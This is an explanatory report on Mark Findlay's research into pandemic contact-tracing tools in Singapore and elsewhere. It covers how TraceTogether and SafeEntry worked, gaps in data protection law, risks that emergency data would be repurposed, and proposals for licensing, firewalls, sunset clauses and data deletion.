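# Mark Findlay on pandemic surveillance, contact tracing and responsible data use

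## The contact tracing tools and Findlay's papers on them

Contact tracing means finding people who were near an infected person so that health workers can warn, test or isolate them. Tracers traditionally did this by interview. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments added phone apps, digital check-ins at the doors of shops and offices, and location checks on people in quarantine. Singapore was among the first, launching a Bluetooth programme called TraceTogether in March 2020. These tools also gave public agencies and companies new records of who had met whom and who had gone where.

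Mark Findlay, a professor of law at Singapore Management University, wrote about those records while he directed the university's Centre for AI and Data Governance (CAIDG). Singapore's National Research Foundation funded the work. Findlay and his co-authors accepted the short-term need for the tools but were concerned that the data, and the powers to collect it, could outlast the emergency unless governments built in limits from the start.

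Findlay wrote most of the papers with colleagues. *Ethics, AI, Mass Data and Pandemic Challenges* (Findlay, Loke and colleagues, 2020), CAIDG research paper No. 2020/02, describes the measures in Singapore and China, tabulates those of some thirty countries and regions, and sets out the ethical problems they raised. His co-authors were Jia Yuan Loke, Nydia Remolina and Benjamin Tham, all research associates at the centre, which posted a summary of the paper on 12 May 2020. Later that month, Findlay and Remolina (2020) published No. 2020/04, *Regulating Personal Data Usage in COVID-19 Control Conditions*. A chapter version with the same title (Findlay and Remolina, 2022) appeared in *Regulatory Insights on Artificial Intelligence*, a book that Findlay co-edited. *AI and Data Use* (Wee and Findlay, 2020), No. 2020/10, is about public unease with the technology. It is dated 14 September 2020,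 and Findlay wrote it with Alicia Wee, another research associate. Findlay alone wrote *TraceTogether and SafeEntry were never foolproof*, a commentary that the Singapore broadcaster CNA published on 25 July 2021.

The SMU Centre for AI & Data Governance's *COVID-19 Responses* (2021), a compendium from the same month, draws on seven pandemic papers, six of them by Findlay alone or with colleagues. Three of the six are the CAIDG papers above. The other three are a paper with Tham on vaccine research and access, and two that Findlay wrote alone, one on the rule of law as a support for ethics codes and one on the gap between rising financial markets and failing economies. Of these three, the paper on the rule of law is the most relevant to surveillance.

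### What the tools were for

Findlay and colleagues separated pandemic surveillance tools by purpose, because each purpose calls for different data. Commentators in 2020 often used "contact tracing" for everything a government did with phones. The categories Findlay and colleagues list include the four below and the quarantine of whole groups, such as the migrant workers in Singapore's dormitories.

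| Task | What the authority has to know | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying contacts | Who was near the infected person | Interviews, CCTV and card records; TraceTogether |
| Enforcing quarantine | Whether a given person is at a given address | Location checks by text message in Singapore; electronic wristbands in Hong Kong |
| Logging entry to venues | Who went in, where and when | SafeEntry in Singapore; QR codes on public transport in Shenyang, China |
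| Mapping movement | Where infected people have travelled, or how crowds move | Aggregated phone network data in Austria and Switzerland |

Phone-based contact tracing comes in two forms. Location tracing records where a person has been, using GPS, phone network data or check-ins. Proximity tracing records which phones were near each other, usually by Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, but not where this happened. That is often enough for finding contacts, because a tracer can warn the people who were near an infected bus passenger without knowing which bus they were on.

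A phone's Bluetooth log is not enough to check whether someone is obeying a quarantine order, because it is empty both when the person stays home alone and when they walk along a deserted street. Officials also need the person's location, so Singapore used a separate system for people under a Stay-Home Notice, its 14-day isolation order. Officials sent text messages at various times of day, and recipients had an hour to open a link and let the web page read their phone's position by GPS. Officials also made random calls and house visits, and asked people to photograph their surroundings. Findlay and colleagues examined the browser function behind the link and concluded that it probably took a single reading each time, because continuous tracking would have stopped as soon as the user closed the page and would have made the repeated messages pointless.

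Proximity data can also reveal location, however. If a phone detects a Bluetooth device whose position is known, the phone's own position can be inferred. Findlay and colleagues listed this among the risks of proximity apps, since a government could expand what an app does while still using Bluetooth.

The apps also did not make human tracers redundant. Findlay and colleagues drew on Jason Bay's warning, published on a Singapore government technology blog in April 2020, that automated tracing was no panacea. Bluetooth cannot detect whether a room was well ventilated, which affects the risk of infection, and somebody has to tell a frightened person about the exposure and explain what to do next.

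### How TraceTogether and SafeEntry worked

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, built TraceTogether with the Ministry of Health. Using it was voluntary at first. The process ran as follows:

1. A central authority issues encrypted temporary IDs to each phone that runs the app.
2. The phone broadcasts an ID over Bluetooth Low Energy, a version of Bluetooth that uses little power, and listens for the IDs of other phones.
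3. When two such phones come within range, each stores a record of the encounter. The app does not read the user's address book or automatically collect location data.
4. If a user tests positive, the ministry asks that person to share the stored records.
5. The ministry matches the IDs in those records to other users, and tracers contact them.

The CAIDG papers classify TraceTogether differently. Findlay and colleagues described it as decentralised, while Findlay and Remolina, writing a few weeks later, put Singapore among the countries with a centralised model, in which a remote server makes the matches. The two labels apply to different stages. Until somebody tests positive, the encounter records stay on individual phones and no central database of meetings exists, which is why Findlay and colleagues called the system decentralised. By contrast, they called Shenyang's scheme centralised.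 Passengers there scanned a code on boarding and alighting, and every scan went straight to a server. After a positive test, though, TraceTogether's records go to the ministry, which does the matching, and this stage fits Findlay and Remolina's label.

This report follows the second, standard usage, in which a system is centralised if an authority's server matches contacts and decentralised if users' phones do. Leins, Culnane and Rubinstein (2020), of the University of Melbourne, classed TraceTogether as centralised, pointing to the central authority's role in issuing the IDs. They held that decentralised systems protect privacy better and are no harder to build. The difference matters because an authority that issues the IDs can use them to identify people. In a decentralised system, a phone can check whether it has received an infected user's code, and the authority need never receive a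 list of that user's contacts.

SafeEntry, the digital check-in system for venues, was simpler and collected more from the start. A visitor scanned a QR code at the entrance, and the system recorded the visit against the visitor's national identity number. By 9 May 2020 more than 16,000 venues had it. The records went straight to a government server and were never held only on the visitor's phone. Findlay and Remolina quoted the official terms, under which only authorised officers would see the data, for contact tracing, and the government would purge it once it was no longer needed for tracing. The terms also allowed officials to strip out identities and use the data for analytics. Singapore's health ministry published detailed infection figures every day, a flow of information that Findlay and Remolina called exemplary. They were less impressed by the launch of SafeEntry, when the government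 explained the central storage only on a website.

Two people who entered the same shopping mall within an hour of each other may never have come within fifty metres. SafeEntry's check-in log could not show whether they had been close to each other, but TraceTogether's Bluetooth log could, provided both were running it. By 2021 the government had combined the two systems, and at many venues people had to check in with the TraceTogether app or a token, a small device that did the same job as the phone.

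The CAIDG papers refer throughout to "AI-assisted" technologies, although neither system requires machine learning. Phones swap codes and a server looks them up. Findlay and colleagues conceded in a footnote that Bluetooth and GPS may not count as AI on a narrower definition. They kept the term because both run mainly through smartphones, which depend on algorithms. Wee and Findlay also said they read the term in its broadest sense, which would cover almost any app. The label was useful because it let Findlay and Remolina apply to tracing tools the ethical principles that governments and companies had already adopted for AI and big data, but their concerns about who holds the data, and for how long, do not depend on it.

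### Why uptake matters

A proximity tracing app records an encounter only if both people are running it. Suppose that a share *p* of the population runs the app, and that whether people run it is unrelated to whom they meet. Each person in an encounter then has a probability *p* of running it, so the app logs about *p*² of all encounters.

Findlay and colleagues reported that about 16% of people in Singapore had downloaded TraceTogether by 4 April 2020, when 50–75% seemed necessary. Because both people in an encounter need the app, 16% uptake would log 0.16², or 2.6%, of encounters. Uptake of 60% would log 36%, and 75% would log 56%. Logging half of all encounters would require about 71% uptake. For the same reason, late adopters add more than early ones. Going from 16% to 26% uptake adds about four percentage points of encounters, while going from 60% to 70% adds thirteen.

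The independence assumption is a simplification, because families, friends and colleagues tend to make the same choice about an app. Users therefore probably meet other users more often than they would by chance, which makes the true share higher than *p*². If users and non-users have equally many encounters, the share still cannot exceed *p*. With 16% uptake, for example, the app would log 16% of encounters if users met only each other.

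Download counts also overstate use. In the CNA commentary, Findlay pointed out that nothing prevented people from scanning in at a mall and then switching off Bluetooth, which left a check-in but no record of whom they met. A cluster of infections in karaoke lounges prompted the commentary. Many of the lounges were inside malls, where visitors had to check in only at the building's entrance. A second cluster, at Jurong Fishery Port, had reached 541 cases. Fish from the port went to wet markets, where check-in had not been compulsory, and many older people had been reluctant to use the app or the token. Findlay concluded that the technology could not make up for a lack of cooperation.

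Phone ownership also limits how many encounters an app can log. Findlay and colleagues put the share of people with a suitable device at about half worldwide and 70–80% in developed countries. By the same arithmetic, if every owner of a suitable phone ran an app, it would log about a quarter of encounters worldwide. Few countries came near their limit. Chen and Thio (2021) compared systems across many jurisdictions and found that most governments had struggled with low uptake, which limited what the tools could do.

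This matters for the ethics as well as the engineering, because an app starts collecting data from its first user but finds few contacts until a large part of the population has joined. Findlay and Remolina accepted tracing technology in the short term, as the earlier paper had, but added the condition that somebody must be able to show it is fit for purpose. Their footnote to this condition is about uptake.

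### The gap in data protection law

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act did not generally apply to the bodies that ran these tools. Findlay and colleagues explained that the Act excluded public agencies and organisations that collected, used or disclosed data on an agency's behalf. The health ministry therefore did not have the duties that the Act placed on private companies, including duties to obtain consent, keep to a stated purpose, let people see and correct their data, and stop holding data that was no longer needed. Singapore also has no constitutional right to privacy.

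Other rules did cover government data. Some were in statutes on particular subjects, such as the Official Secrets Act and the Infectious Diseases Act, which governs when health officials may disclose information to stop an outbreak. Others were in the Government Instruction Manuals, which set out how agencies must use, keep, share and secure personal data. The government does not publish the manuals, so people could not look up the rules an agency was supposed to follow when handling their data.

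Consent would in any case have meant little for the quarantine checks. Leaving home without a reasonable excuse, or not being contactable at a reasonable time, was an offence that carried a fine of up to S$10,000, six months in prison or both. Findlay and colleagues compared answering the text message to filing a tax return on time, and said that neither amounts to consent that could authorise the state to collect the data. A privacy statement on the web page protected the location readings instead. It promised that officials would use them only to check compliance, and would destroy them within six months of the end of the measures unless they needed them for enforcement.

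The firmest safeguard was the Public Sector (Governance) Act 2018, under which an official who knowingly or recklessly discloses government data without authorisation faces a fine of up to S$5,000, two years in prison or both. This can deter officials from leaking check-in records, but it does not cover disclosures that the government has approved.

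## Findlay's argument that emergency surveillance could outlast the pandemic

A government that approves a disclosure can pass data to an agency that had no part in collecting it. Findlay and colleagues were mainly concerned with later uses of this kind, and they opened their ethics paper with three questions. The first was whether governments in different places were using the tools for the same purposes, and how anyone could monitor whether they achieved them. The second was whether those purposes were clear, contained and justified by what the tools could do. The third was what ethical problems the tools and their data would cause in the medium term, once the danger had eased and ordinary medicine had taken over.

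They approached the first two questions mainly by comparing each tool's stated purpose with the data it collected, and did no monitoring of their own. The medium term had no fixed starting date. They did not expect scientists to agree soon on when the pandemic was over, so politicians would decide when to end the crisis measures. In many countries, the government that held the data would also decide how long the emergency lasted.

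### Stated goals and wider goals

Findlay and colleagues distinguished between a tool's "extant" and "expansive" goals. The extant goal is the immediate purpose a government states during the health crisis, such as finding the people an infected person has met. Expansive goals are other purposes the same data could serve, mostly later. The authors quoted the journalist Timandra Harkness, who thought a record of who had been close to whom could interest blackmailers and over-enthusiastic police officers.

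They found it difficult to challenge the existing goals during an emergency, but they were concerned about the methods and the data those methods left behind. In early April 2020, confirmed cases in the United States, Spain and Germany had been doubling about every two and a half days, so a five-day delay would let cases quadruple. There was no vaccine, and hospitals were short of beds and equipment. A government that has phone location data for one task, such as finding contacts, checking quarantines, logging entry to venues or mapping movement, can use it for another without collecting more.

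Britain's National Health Service had already considered internally whether its planned proximity app could also enforce social distancing, for example by warning people who spent too long outside. Findlay and Remolina added the hypothetical case of a government using venue check-ins to turn people away because of their travel history, ethnicity, religion or finances. This was possible in principle because SafeEntry recorded national identity numbers, which could be linked to other databases. They did not suggest that Singapore was doing this.

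The main precedent in the ethics paper is the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Findlay and colleagues quoted a Zcash Foundation blog post, which said the new surveillance infrastructure gave more power to the institutions whose failure had created the crisis. They also quoted an American Bar Association article on how Congress dismantled the "wall" between surveillance for domestic law enforcement and for foreign intelligence. Removing the wall is the closer parallel to expansive goals, because it weakened a limit on what surveillance could be used for. But the comparison takes up only one paragraph, and they acknowledged that the attacks were not a pandemic. The comparison is evidence that emergency surveillance can last, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

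Singapore's legal position was also different. The authors found that officials had gained no new powers of investigation, search or detention since the end of 2019, because the Infectious Diseases Act already provided them. The government did create new offences, but much of its enforcement power was permanent before the pandemic. The amount of data it could collect changed more than its enforcement powers did.

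Findlay and colleagues based their account of the tools and the law on statutes, official web pages and press reports, but they called their account of what might remain after the crisis "a selective and speculative enterprise" that required "some guesswork". Findlay and Remolina were more confident a few weeks later. They predicted that anyone who kept personal data after the lockdown would probably keep it for longer than first proposed, and wrote that it "will be repurposed". They cited no evidence for this firmer wording, so it is better read as a forecast.

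### Consent and the stay-home notices

The consent argument is less speculative because it depends on the wording of Singapore's regulations. People under a Stay-Home Notice who did not respond to the location requests risked a fine or prison under an offence the government added on 26 March 2020.

A foreign employee who broke the notice could also lose their work pass, and a permanent resident could lose their re-entry permit. Schools could suspend or dismiss students. Health officers could arrest without a warrant anyone who left home, and could enter premises by force.

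Findlay and colleagues argued that answering under threat of prosecution, like filing the tax return, was not consent. A government therefore cannot later cite people's cooperation as a reason to use the readings for something else, and the limits on later use have to come from something other than consent. The lack of consent does not make the checks wrong, and they did not say that it did.

The privacy statement on the web page that collected the readings set a six-month limit on keeping them. The six months began only when the government had ended the notices "and any other related precautionary measures", so the limit had no fixed date and the government controlled when the period started. The authors offered two interpretations of the statement. It might show that officials recognised a risk to privacy even without a constitutional right to it. Less generously, it might be little more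 than a standard compliance notice.

The check's design set a firmer limit, because the web page could read a phone's position but could not retrieve card payments or past locations. The authors made a similar point about the "smart doorbells" that two Beijing districts used to monitor home quarantine. The camera sent a six-second video to a community worker's phone when somebody opened the door or a visitor arrived, and it filmed only the area outside the home. Neither tool could give a later government data that had never been collected.

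TraceTogether was voluntary at first. Findlay and Remolina agreed that governments should not make tracing apps compulsory, but they called the comfort of voluntary use "cold and conditional" and doubted that people could give informed consent in a pandemic.

### Fear, social pressure and health codes

Part of the reason for that doubt is "anxiety governance", a term used in both papers. Findlay and colleagues argued that people who fear for their safety become willing to give up protections they would normally insist on. Compliance also becomes a mark of good citizenship, so people who don't comply risk discrimination and rejection. The authors called this pressure "indirect compulsion". Someone might install an app to be a good citizen without knowing that a government could use it to extend emergency measures beyond the crisis, an extension that person might oppose.

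Their example was Australia, where the government was sending mass text messages and running marketing campaigns about the pandemic as it launched its own tracing app. They noted that texts could also tell people how many of their neighbours had downloaded the app, since an unfavourable comparison might persuade those who hadn't. They cited a study of tax compliance as evidence for this effect. Findlay and Remolina called the approach a "shaming" strategy.

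Both papers say the strategy seemed to be working for governments, but the uptake of tracing apps only weakly supports this. Few people in Singapore had downloaded TraceTogether by early April 2020, and Findlay and Remolina themselves wrote that large parts of society were unwilling to trust such apps. Social pressure may have made refusal uncomfortable, but it had not persuaded most people to take part.

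A voluntary app is much harder to refuse when people need it to go anywhere, including to work. Findlay and colleagues described Alipay Health Code, a Chinese government app backed by the technology company Alibaba. It gave each user a red, yellow or green code that determined how freely they could move. The colour depended partly on how close the user had been to infected people or outbreak locations, but users could not find out exactly how the app chose it. In their table of national measures, Findlay and colleagues listed the app as a requirement in more than 200 Chinese cities. They also quoted Harkness, who wrote that it was not compulsory but that even local movement might be impossible without it.

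Harkness also wrote that the app sent users' identities and locations to a server that the police could access, and that the police could use the data to enforce quarantine. The authors wrote more cautiously in their own discussion that the app "also seems to share information with the police", relying on a *New York Times* report from March 2020.

Enforcing quarantine is still a health purpose, so police access does not by itself prove repurposing, which means using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. But it does give health data to an agency with many other uses for it. The authors objected to the lack of transparency. In an emergency, new and undeclared sharing arrangements can replace the usual agreements, leaving the public little chance to learn how officials are using the data or to demand checks on that use.

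### How an infection record could follow a worker

Findlay and Remolina gave a more personal example of data outlasting its purpose. Singapore's infection reports described one group as the majority of infections and identified it by where its members were quarantined. The authors did not name the group, but the description fits the migrant workers in the dormitories, where most of the second wave occurred. A worker might be content to appear in a percentage but object to a record that still identified them, after recovery, as someone who had had the virus. That record could come up whenever they looked for work, needed a medical clearance or applied to extend an immigration permit.

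For this to happen, somebody would have to keep a record that identified the worker, and an employer, clinic or immigration office would have to see it and hold the past infection against the worker. The papers support parts of this sequence. Singapore's published reports gave patients case names, but Findlay and colleagues wrote that linking these back to real people was "easy and intended".

They also cited evidence that people hold an illness against those who have had it. Some Ebola survivors in West Africa lost their homes or jobs. In South Korea, officials linked 63% of the country's first 7,300 cases to the Shincheonji Church of Jesus, and the church then reported 4,000 incidents against its members, including dismissals and bullying at work. Neither paper includes a case of a Singapore employer or immigration officer using an old infection record. Findlay and Remolina wrote only that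 the stigma could return.

Daniel Susser's work on privacy supports their concern. In *Pandemic surveillance*, he warned that careless handling of test results or contact tracing data could lead to discrimination in housing and employment. He added that such data also exposes people who never supplied it, because one person's positive test suggests that the people they live and work with may have the virus too.

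Findlay and Remolina compared a worker's infection record to a criminal record. Some jurisdictions let criminal records expire, because a permanent record makes it harder for offenders to return to productive life. The case for letting infection records expire is stronger, since the worker has done nothing wrong.

Their wider account of discrimination helps to explain the harm. They described it partly as a problem of wrong categories. Authorities in an emergency have to sort people quickly, and they can go wrong in several ways:

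- They create new categories, such as "infectious". Precautions for infectious people are fair, but the label also led to bullying of patients, their families and health workers.
- They separate people who are alike. In many countries, people were more likely to treat Chinese, African or Hispanic people as infectious than others with the same exposure.
- They group people who differ. An order to keep a distance from others assumes that everyone can do so, which was untrue of workers in crowded dormitories.

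Long after an outbreak, an old infection record can still wrongly class a recovered worker as someone who could infect others. If an employer treats every former dormitory resident as a risk, workers who never had the virus are misclassified too. The papers describe a historical case of such sorting in San Francisco in 1900. After a suspected plague death, the authorities roped off Chinatown, let white people leave and kept Chinese people in, regardless of who had been exposed to the disease.

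Repurposed data can put people in the wrong category. Findlay and Remolina imagined a person whose phone places them in a building that also contains a gay nightclub. If health officials combine that location with tracing data, they may make an assumption about the person, which stands until somebody corrects it.

An infection record could also bring advantages. In 2020, governments and companies were considering "immunity passports", which would let people with antibodies return to work before those who had avoided the virus. Findlay and colleagues objected that this would divide citizens by an uncertain medical status. The World Health Organization had found too little evidence that antibodies prevented a second infection.

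### The public-health case for keeping the data

The case for these tools begins with speed. In *Ethics of instantaneous contact tracing using mobile phone apps*, Parker, Fraser and colleagues (2020) pointed out that many people passed on the virus before they had symptoms. A tracer who starts with interviews may reach contacts only after they have infected others, while an app can alert them at once. In *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing*, Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2020) examined whether isolating patients and tracing their contacts could control the epidemic. According to the summary published with their paper, the emergency called for faster action "however imperfect the data".

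*Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a systematic review of 32 studies, concludes that health workers have two to three days from a patient's first symptoms to isolate the patient and quarantine at least 80% of the contacts. In one modelling result, prompt and thorough tracing cut the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, from 2.2 to 0.57. Starting with 100 cases, the fifth round of infection would bring about 5,150 new cases at the higher rate and about six at the lower. The reviewers rated the modelling evidence as high-certainty, provided that tracing was prompt and thorough and quarantine was effective, but they rated the evidence from actual outbreaks as very low-certainty.

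Better field evidence came after Findlay's first papers. Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021), in *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*, analysed millions of contacts from Norway's first app, which covered 12.5% of adults. They estimated that at least 11% of the close contacts the app discovered could not have been identified by manual tracers. This is a real gain, but at that uptake the app would have logged only about 1.6% of encounters between adults if users and non-users mixed at random.

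Some writers thought the benefit of contact tracing apps justified making them compulsory. Basu (2020), in *Effective Contact Tracing for COVID-19 Using Mobile Phones*, defended India's decision to make its Aarogya Setu app mandatory in certain situations as a legitimate measure during a public health emergency.

The need for speed justifies collecting data, but not keeping it afterwards. Findlay and colleagues themselves gave a reason to keep it. The virus might circulate for years, and records of one outbreak could help officials predict the next. If the records showed that social distancing had greatly slowed the spread, for example, officials would know to use it again. This is a serious problem for their position because preventing the next wave is arguably the tool's original purpose, so a government could keep the data for years and truthfully say it had never repurposed it.

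The authors cited mixed evidence on how useful movement data had been in earlier outbreaks. Researchers had used signals from phone masts to predict the spread of malaria in Kenya, but a 2016 study suggested that movement data had been of little use against Ebola and MERS, partly because organisations coordinated poorly and could not make sense of so much raw data.

On this view, the practical question is how to use health data, since people would die if it went unused. Susser held that privacy is valuable for what it makes possible and that societies can weigh it against other goods. He thought even committed defenders of privacy would probably accept some compulsory disclosure to end a pandemic, especially with safeguards against other uses. He also argued that privacy, like health, is a public good and not only an individual one, because a society without it is more conformist and less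 open. *Ethics and governance for digital disease surveillance* supports a similar position, in which governments may use the tools but a body that includes members of the public oversees particular uses of the data.

Findlay and colleagues would have agreed with much of this. They included a summary of an essay by Hu Yong of Peking University, who stressed the importance of timely data in an outbreak, such as who shared a flight or a home with a patient. Hu accepted limits on privacy as an exception, provided there were safeguards and the data was used fairly. The disagreement is about what happens when the exceptional period ends.

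Findlay and his co-authors argue that the chance of COVID-19 returning is not enough to justify keeping the surveillance system. Other respiratory diseases return every season and kill people, yet health authorities do not use them to justify such intrusive personal surveillance. This comparison was weak in the spring of 2020, when a new virus was overwhelming hospitals and there was no vaccine, but it becomes stronger as COVID-19 comes to resemble the seasonal diseases. A government that wants to keep tracking people's contacts for COVID-19 should be able to explain why it does not do so for influenza.

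The authors did not demand deletion in every case. If surveillance stayed in place to prevent new outbreaks, they wanted regular reviews of its original terms, especially its limited health objectives. Otherwise, they warned, the data could become a "stalking horse" for other forms of social control.

Their own example also suggests that researchers could keep less data about individuals. To learn whether distancing slowed the spread, researchers need to know how groups of people moved and how infections changed, but they rarely need to know whether a particular worker was ill in April. Removing names would not guarantee anonymity, since Findlay and Remolina cited a 2013 study in which two random points of time and place were enough to single out half of the people in a dataset. But it would make it harder for an employer to discover a job applicant's old infection. Findlay and colleagues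 thought it was too early to set a timetable for ending the surveillance, but saw no reason to delay agreeing that it should end.

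## Findlay's proposals for limiting and deleting pandemic data

Findlay and Remolina also set no end date, but they proposed rules and institutions for ending the surveillance. They wanted governments to create these as they introduced the tools, without waiting for agreement on when the emergency would be over.

### Promoters and the three bodies

Their basic rule is that whoever advocates, promotes and administers a technology, whom they call the promoter, has the first responsibility for preventing harm from the personal data it produces. In their view, proposals for regulation often listed duties without specifying who had them. This mistake is easy to make with a tracing app because a ministry, a software agency and phone companies may all have worked on it.

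Starting at the design stage, the promoter has to build in checks that the data is accurate, look for bias, and explain the tool's risks as well as its benefits. The authors warned that one wrongly recorded contact could lead to a hundred mistaken notifications or requests to self-quarantine. They also discussed treating companies that promote these tools as "information fiduciaries", with duties of loyalty and care like those of a doctor or lawyer, but acknowledged that this would need courts capable of enforcing such duties.

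In 2020, however, the main promoters were state health agencies, which had their own reasons to keep the data. Findlay and Remolina expected promoters to deal with most problems themselves, but only if they were acting in the public interest. They therefore proposed three bodies to support and supervise the promoters.

The COVID Personal Data Commissioner would be an independent agency, preferably with powers set by statute. It would license the technologies, their databases and the arrangements for ending them. It would also hear complaints, decide who could access personal data, and research the problems likely to arise as the crisis receded. The Commissioner would report to a board drawn from civil society, other data protection bodies, and the agencies and companies that collected and used the data. Organisations that needed a licence would therefore have a place on the board overseeing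 the licensing agency, and the authors did not explain how the Commissioner would stay independent of them.

Each technology would have an enforced self-regulation unit, responsible for running it properly and eventually shutting it down. Under enforced self-regulation, a model associated with the criminologist John Braithwaite, organisations write and apply their own rules, which an independent regulator can enforce. The Commissioner would be the regulator and would enforce the rules mainly through the licence.

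Civil society empowerment initiatives would give a lasting role to the volunteer groups that had formed during the pandemic to spread safety advice. Findlay and Remolina wanted community groups to monitor the tools, but the initiatives also had a health purpose. They accepted that the strict data protection they proposed might make official disease controls less effective, and suggested that organised volunteers could help make up for that.

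### One app from licence to shutdown

Suppose that a health ministry wants to launch a Bluetooth tracing app. Findlay and Remolina did not work through such a case, but the duties they assigned would apply roughly as follows:

1. The ministry builds protections into the app and applies to the Commissioner for a licence. The licence covers the app, its database and the requirements for ending both. It also obliges the ministry to explain the app's purpose and likely effects in terms that everyone it covers can understand.
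2. The app's self-regulation unit writes detailed rules for running it, after consulting the Commissioner, public agencies, companies and civil society.
3. Once the app is running, the ministry proposes measures of how well it supports contact tracing. The Commissioner oversees these measures and independently verifies the data, while community groups test whether people have understood the risks.
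4. If another body, such as a police force or a university, wants the data, it applies to the Commissioner, who weighs the request against the data protection rules.
5. Users who believe the app has harmed them complain to the Commissioner.
6. When the purpose ends, the unit shuts down the app and its database. Anyone who wants to keep data for longer has to make the case in an open review, in which the data subjects can take part.

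It is unclear who would decide that the purpose had ended if the ministry disagreed. The Commissioner could presumably withdraw the licence, but that would be hard while health officials were warning of another wave.

Findlay and Remolina also did not say how long licensing would take. If cases doubled every two and a half days, as they did in some countries, they would grow almost fiftyfold during a two-week review. An app alone would not prevent that growth, but a government would be reluctant to wait. A provisional licence, which the Commissioner could review after the launch, would reduce the delay.

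The authors gave agencies and companies two reasons to give up data they might prefer to keep. People would be more willing to cooperate in the next pandemic if they had seen organisations handle their data responsibly in this one. Countries whose reputations had suffered from high death tolls could also regain some standing. But these benefits would come later, and perhaps to other people, while an agency that kept the data could use it immediately.

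### Limits on the data

Findlay and Remolina wanted emergency purposes to be clear, contained and achievable. They also wanted state surveillance to have its own legislation, debated by elected representatives, and to rely on general emergency powers only in extreme circumstances.

Findlay and colleagues had already set out a test of necessity and proportionality, based on Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law. On their reading, authorities should collect only the data they need for a specific public-health objective, and the collection should be proportionate to the threat and scientifically justified. An app with very low uptake could fail this test no matter how well it protected its data.

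Findlay and Remolina wanted firewalls, which stop organisations from combining separate databases, to make mass data sharing harder once the emergency conditions had ended. A firewall around SafeEntry, for example, could prevent officials from using national identity numbers to match venue check-ins with immigration files.

They also argued that users should be able to review and delete their data at any time. Asking for consent to every new use might be too slow in a pandemic. They made this argument about location data that companies had already collected, where one person's deletion would do little harm. Deleting the encounter records of someone who had just tested positive would do more harm, since tracers might need them that day. They did not discuss how the right to delete would apply then.

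Findlay and his co-authors wanted a clear plan for permanently erasing all the personal data collected during the pandemic once its purpose had ended. They included anonymised data, which the GDPR does not cover, arguing that it also loses its emergency purpose over time. Erasing the data would make it harder for researchers to prepare for later outbreaks, although the open reviews could allow exceptions.

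Together these limits amount to much of what lawyers call data minimisation, which means collecting, sharing and keeping only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. Necessity limits what is collected, firewalls limit sharing and erasure limits how long data is kept. But neither paper has a section on minimisation or applies it systematically to each item of data that a tool collects. Findlay and Remolina observed, for instance, that SafeEntry could not work without a direct link to a person's national identity number. Applying minimisation would mean asking whether tracers needed that number, or whether a phone number would have been enough to reach someone.

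### Sunset clauses and expiry triggers

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date or when a set condition is met, unless lawmakers renew it. Findlay and Remolina wanted one for any legislative power to collect, store or share pandemic data. When they wrote, about 100 countries had declared states of emergency. They described four emergency laws with expiry dates. Ireland's Health Act 2020 was due to end on 9 November 2020 unless parliament extended it, and France's emergency law within two months unless extended. Scotland's law would last six months and could be extended twice, by up to six months each time. Most provisions of the UK's *Coronavirus Act 2020* would expire after two years.

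They also wrote, incorrectly, that Parliament had to renew the British Act every month under section 98. Section 98 provided for a vote in the House of Commons every six months. If MPs rejected the motion to keep the temporary provisions, ministers had 21 days to end those that did not need the consent of the devolved governments. Alexandra Sinclair, writing for the Legal Action Group, contrasted the Act with the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, under which emergency powers need renewal every 28 days.

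Findlay and Remolina warned that lawmakers may "rubber stamp" a law instead of reviewing it properly. They cited the part of Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 that allowed the indefinite detention of foreign terrorist suspects, which received little scrutiny when it came up for review in 2003.

The Coronavirus Act later gave some support to this warning. Fowler's *Coronavirus Act renewal* (2021) reported that MPs renewed the temporary provisions by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. Parliamentary rules capped a renewal debate at 90 minutes, and the Speaker selected no amendments on either occasion, so MPs had to accept or reject the provisions as a whole. According to the COVID-19 Review Observatory's *Renewing powers under the Coronavirus Act 2020* (2021), a University of Birmingham briefing for MPs, the reviews had so far failed to provide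 the effective "additional safeguards" the Health Secretary had promised.

The votes still had some effect. Fowler found that ministers had given up some powers partly to reassure MPs, and that 13 provisions had expired by October 2021. The Health Foundation, a British charity, recorded that most of the remaining temporary provisions outside devolved areas had expired or would expire on 24 March 2022. Parliament made four measures permanent, covering coroners' services and remote court hearings.

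More seriously, the sunset clause covered few of the powers in use. By Fowler's count, ministers had laid 513 pieces of secondary legislation on the pandemic before Parliament, only 26 of them under the Act. They had imposed lockdowns, face coverings and self-isolation mainly under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which remained in force. A sunset clause in a new emergency law would have had a similar weakness in Singapore, where many of the enforcement powers came from the permanent Infectious Diseases Act.

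Ending a power to collect data also does not delete the data already collected. Findlay and Remolina therefore proposed "sunset" triggers built into the technology and the life of the data, so that expiry would be "a mechanical consequence" rather than depend on a later debate. They gave no technical design. A phone can easily delete each encounter record after a few weeks, but someone would have to activate a trigger tied to the end of the pandemic, because software cannot determine when that has happened. Deleting a record from the phone would also not delete any copy that a ministry had already received.

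### Relying on privacy by design

Supporters of privacy by design would rather build systems that make misuse difficult than rely on later deletion. If a health authority never holds a list of a person's contacts, it cannot leak the list or pass it to the police.

Apple and Google developed a widely discussed decentralised contact tracing system. *COVID-19 contact tracing apps* (Bradford, Aboy and Liddell, 2020) explained that a user who tested positive would upload their phone's Bluetooth codes to a server. Other phones would download infected users' codes daily, look for matches and warn their owners, so information about encounters would largely stay on the phones. Only apps designated by public health authorities could use the system, and the companies made it very difficult for those apps to combine exposure records automatically with users' names and locations.

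Other projects used aggregated data, which describes groups. The Oxford COVID-19 Impact Monitor studied population movements using data from the location data company Cuebiq, which said its users had agreed to share their locations anonymously. The project's website said that "Ethical big data can help save lives". Findlay and colleagues replied that anonymity does not guarantee that data will be used fairly, nor does it prevent future misuse.

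Findlay and Remolina also objected more broadly to relying on privacy by design, because most of the companies that had recently faced scrutiny over their privacy practices already used it. Privacy by design goes only as far as an organisation's culture and commercial interests allow, so they wanted an independent agency to agree clearer design principles with developers and check their compliance.

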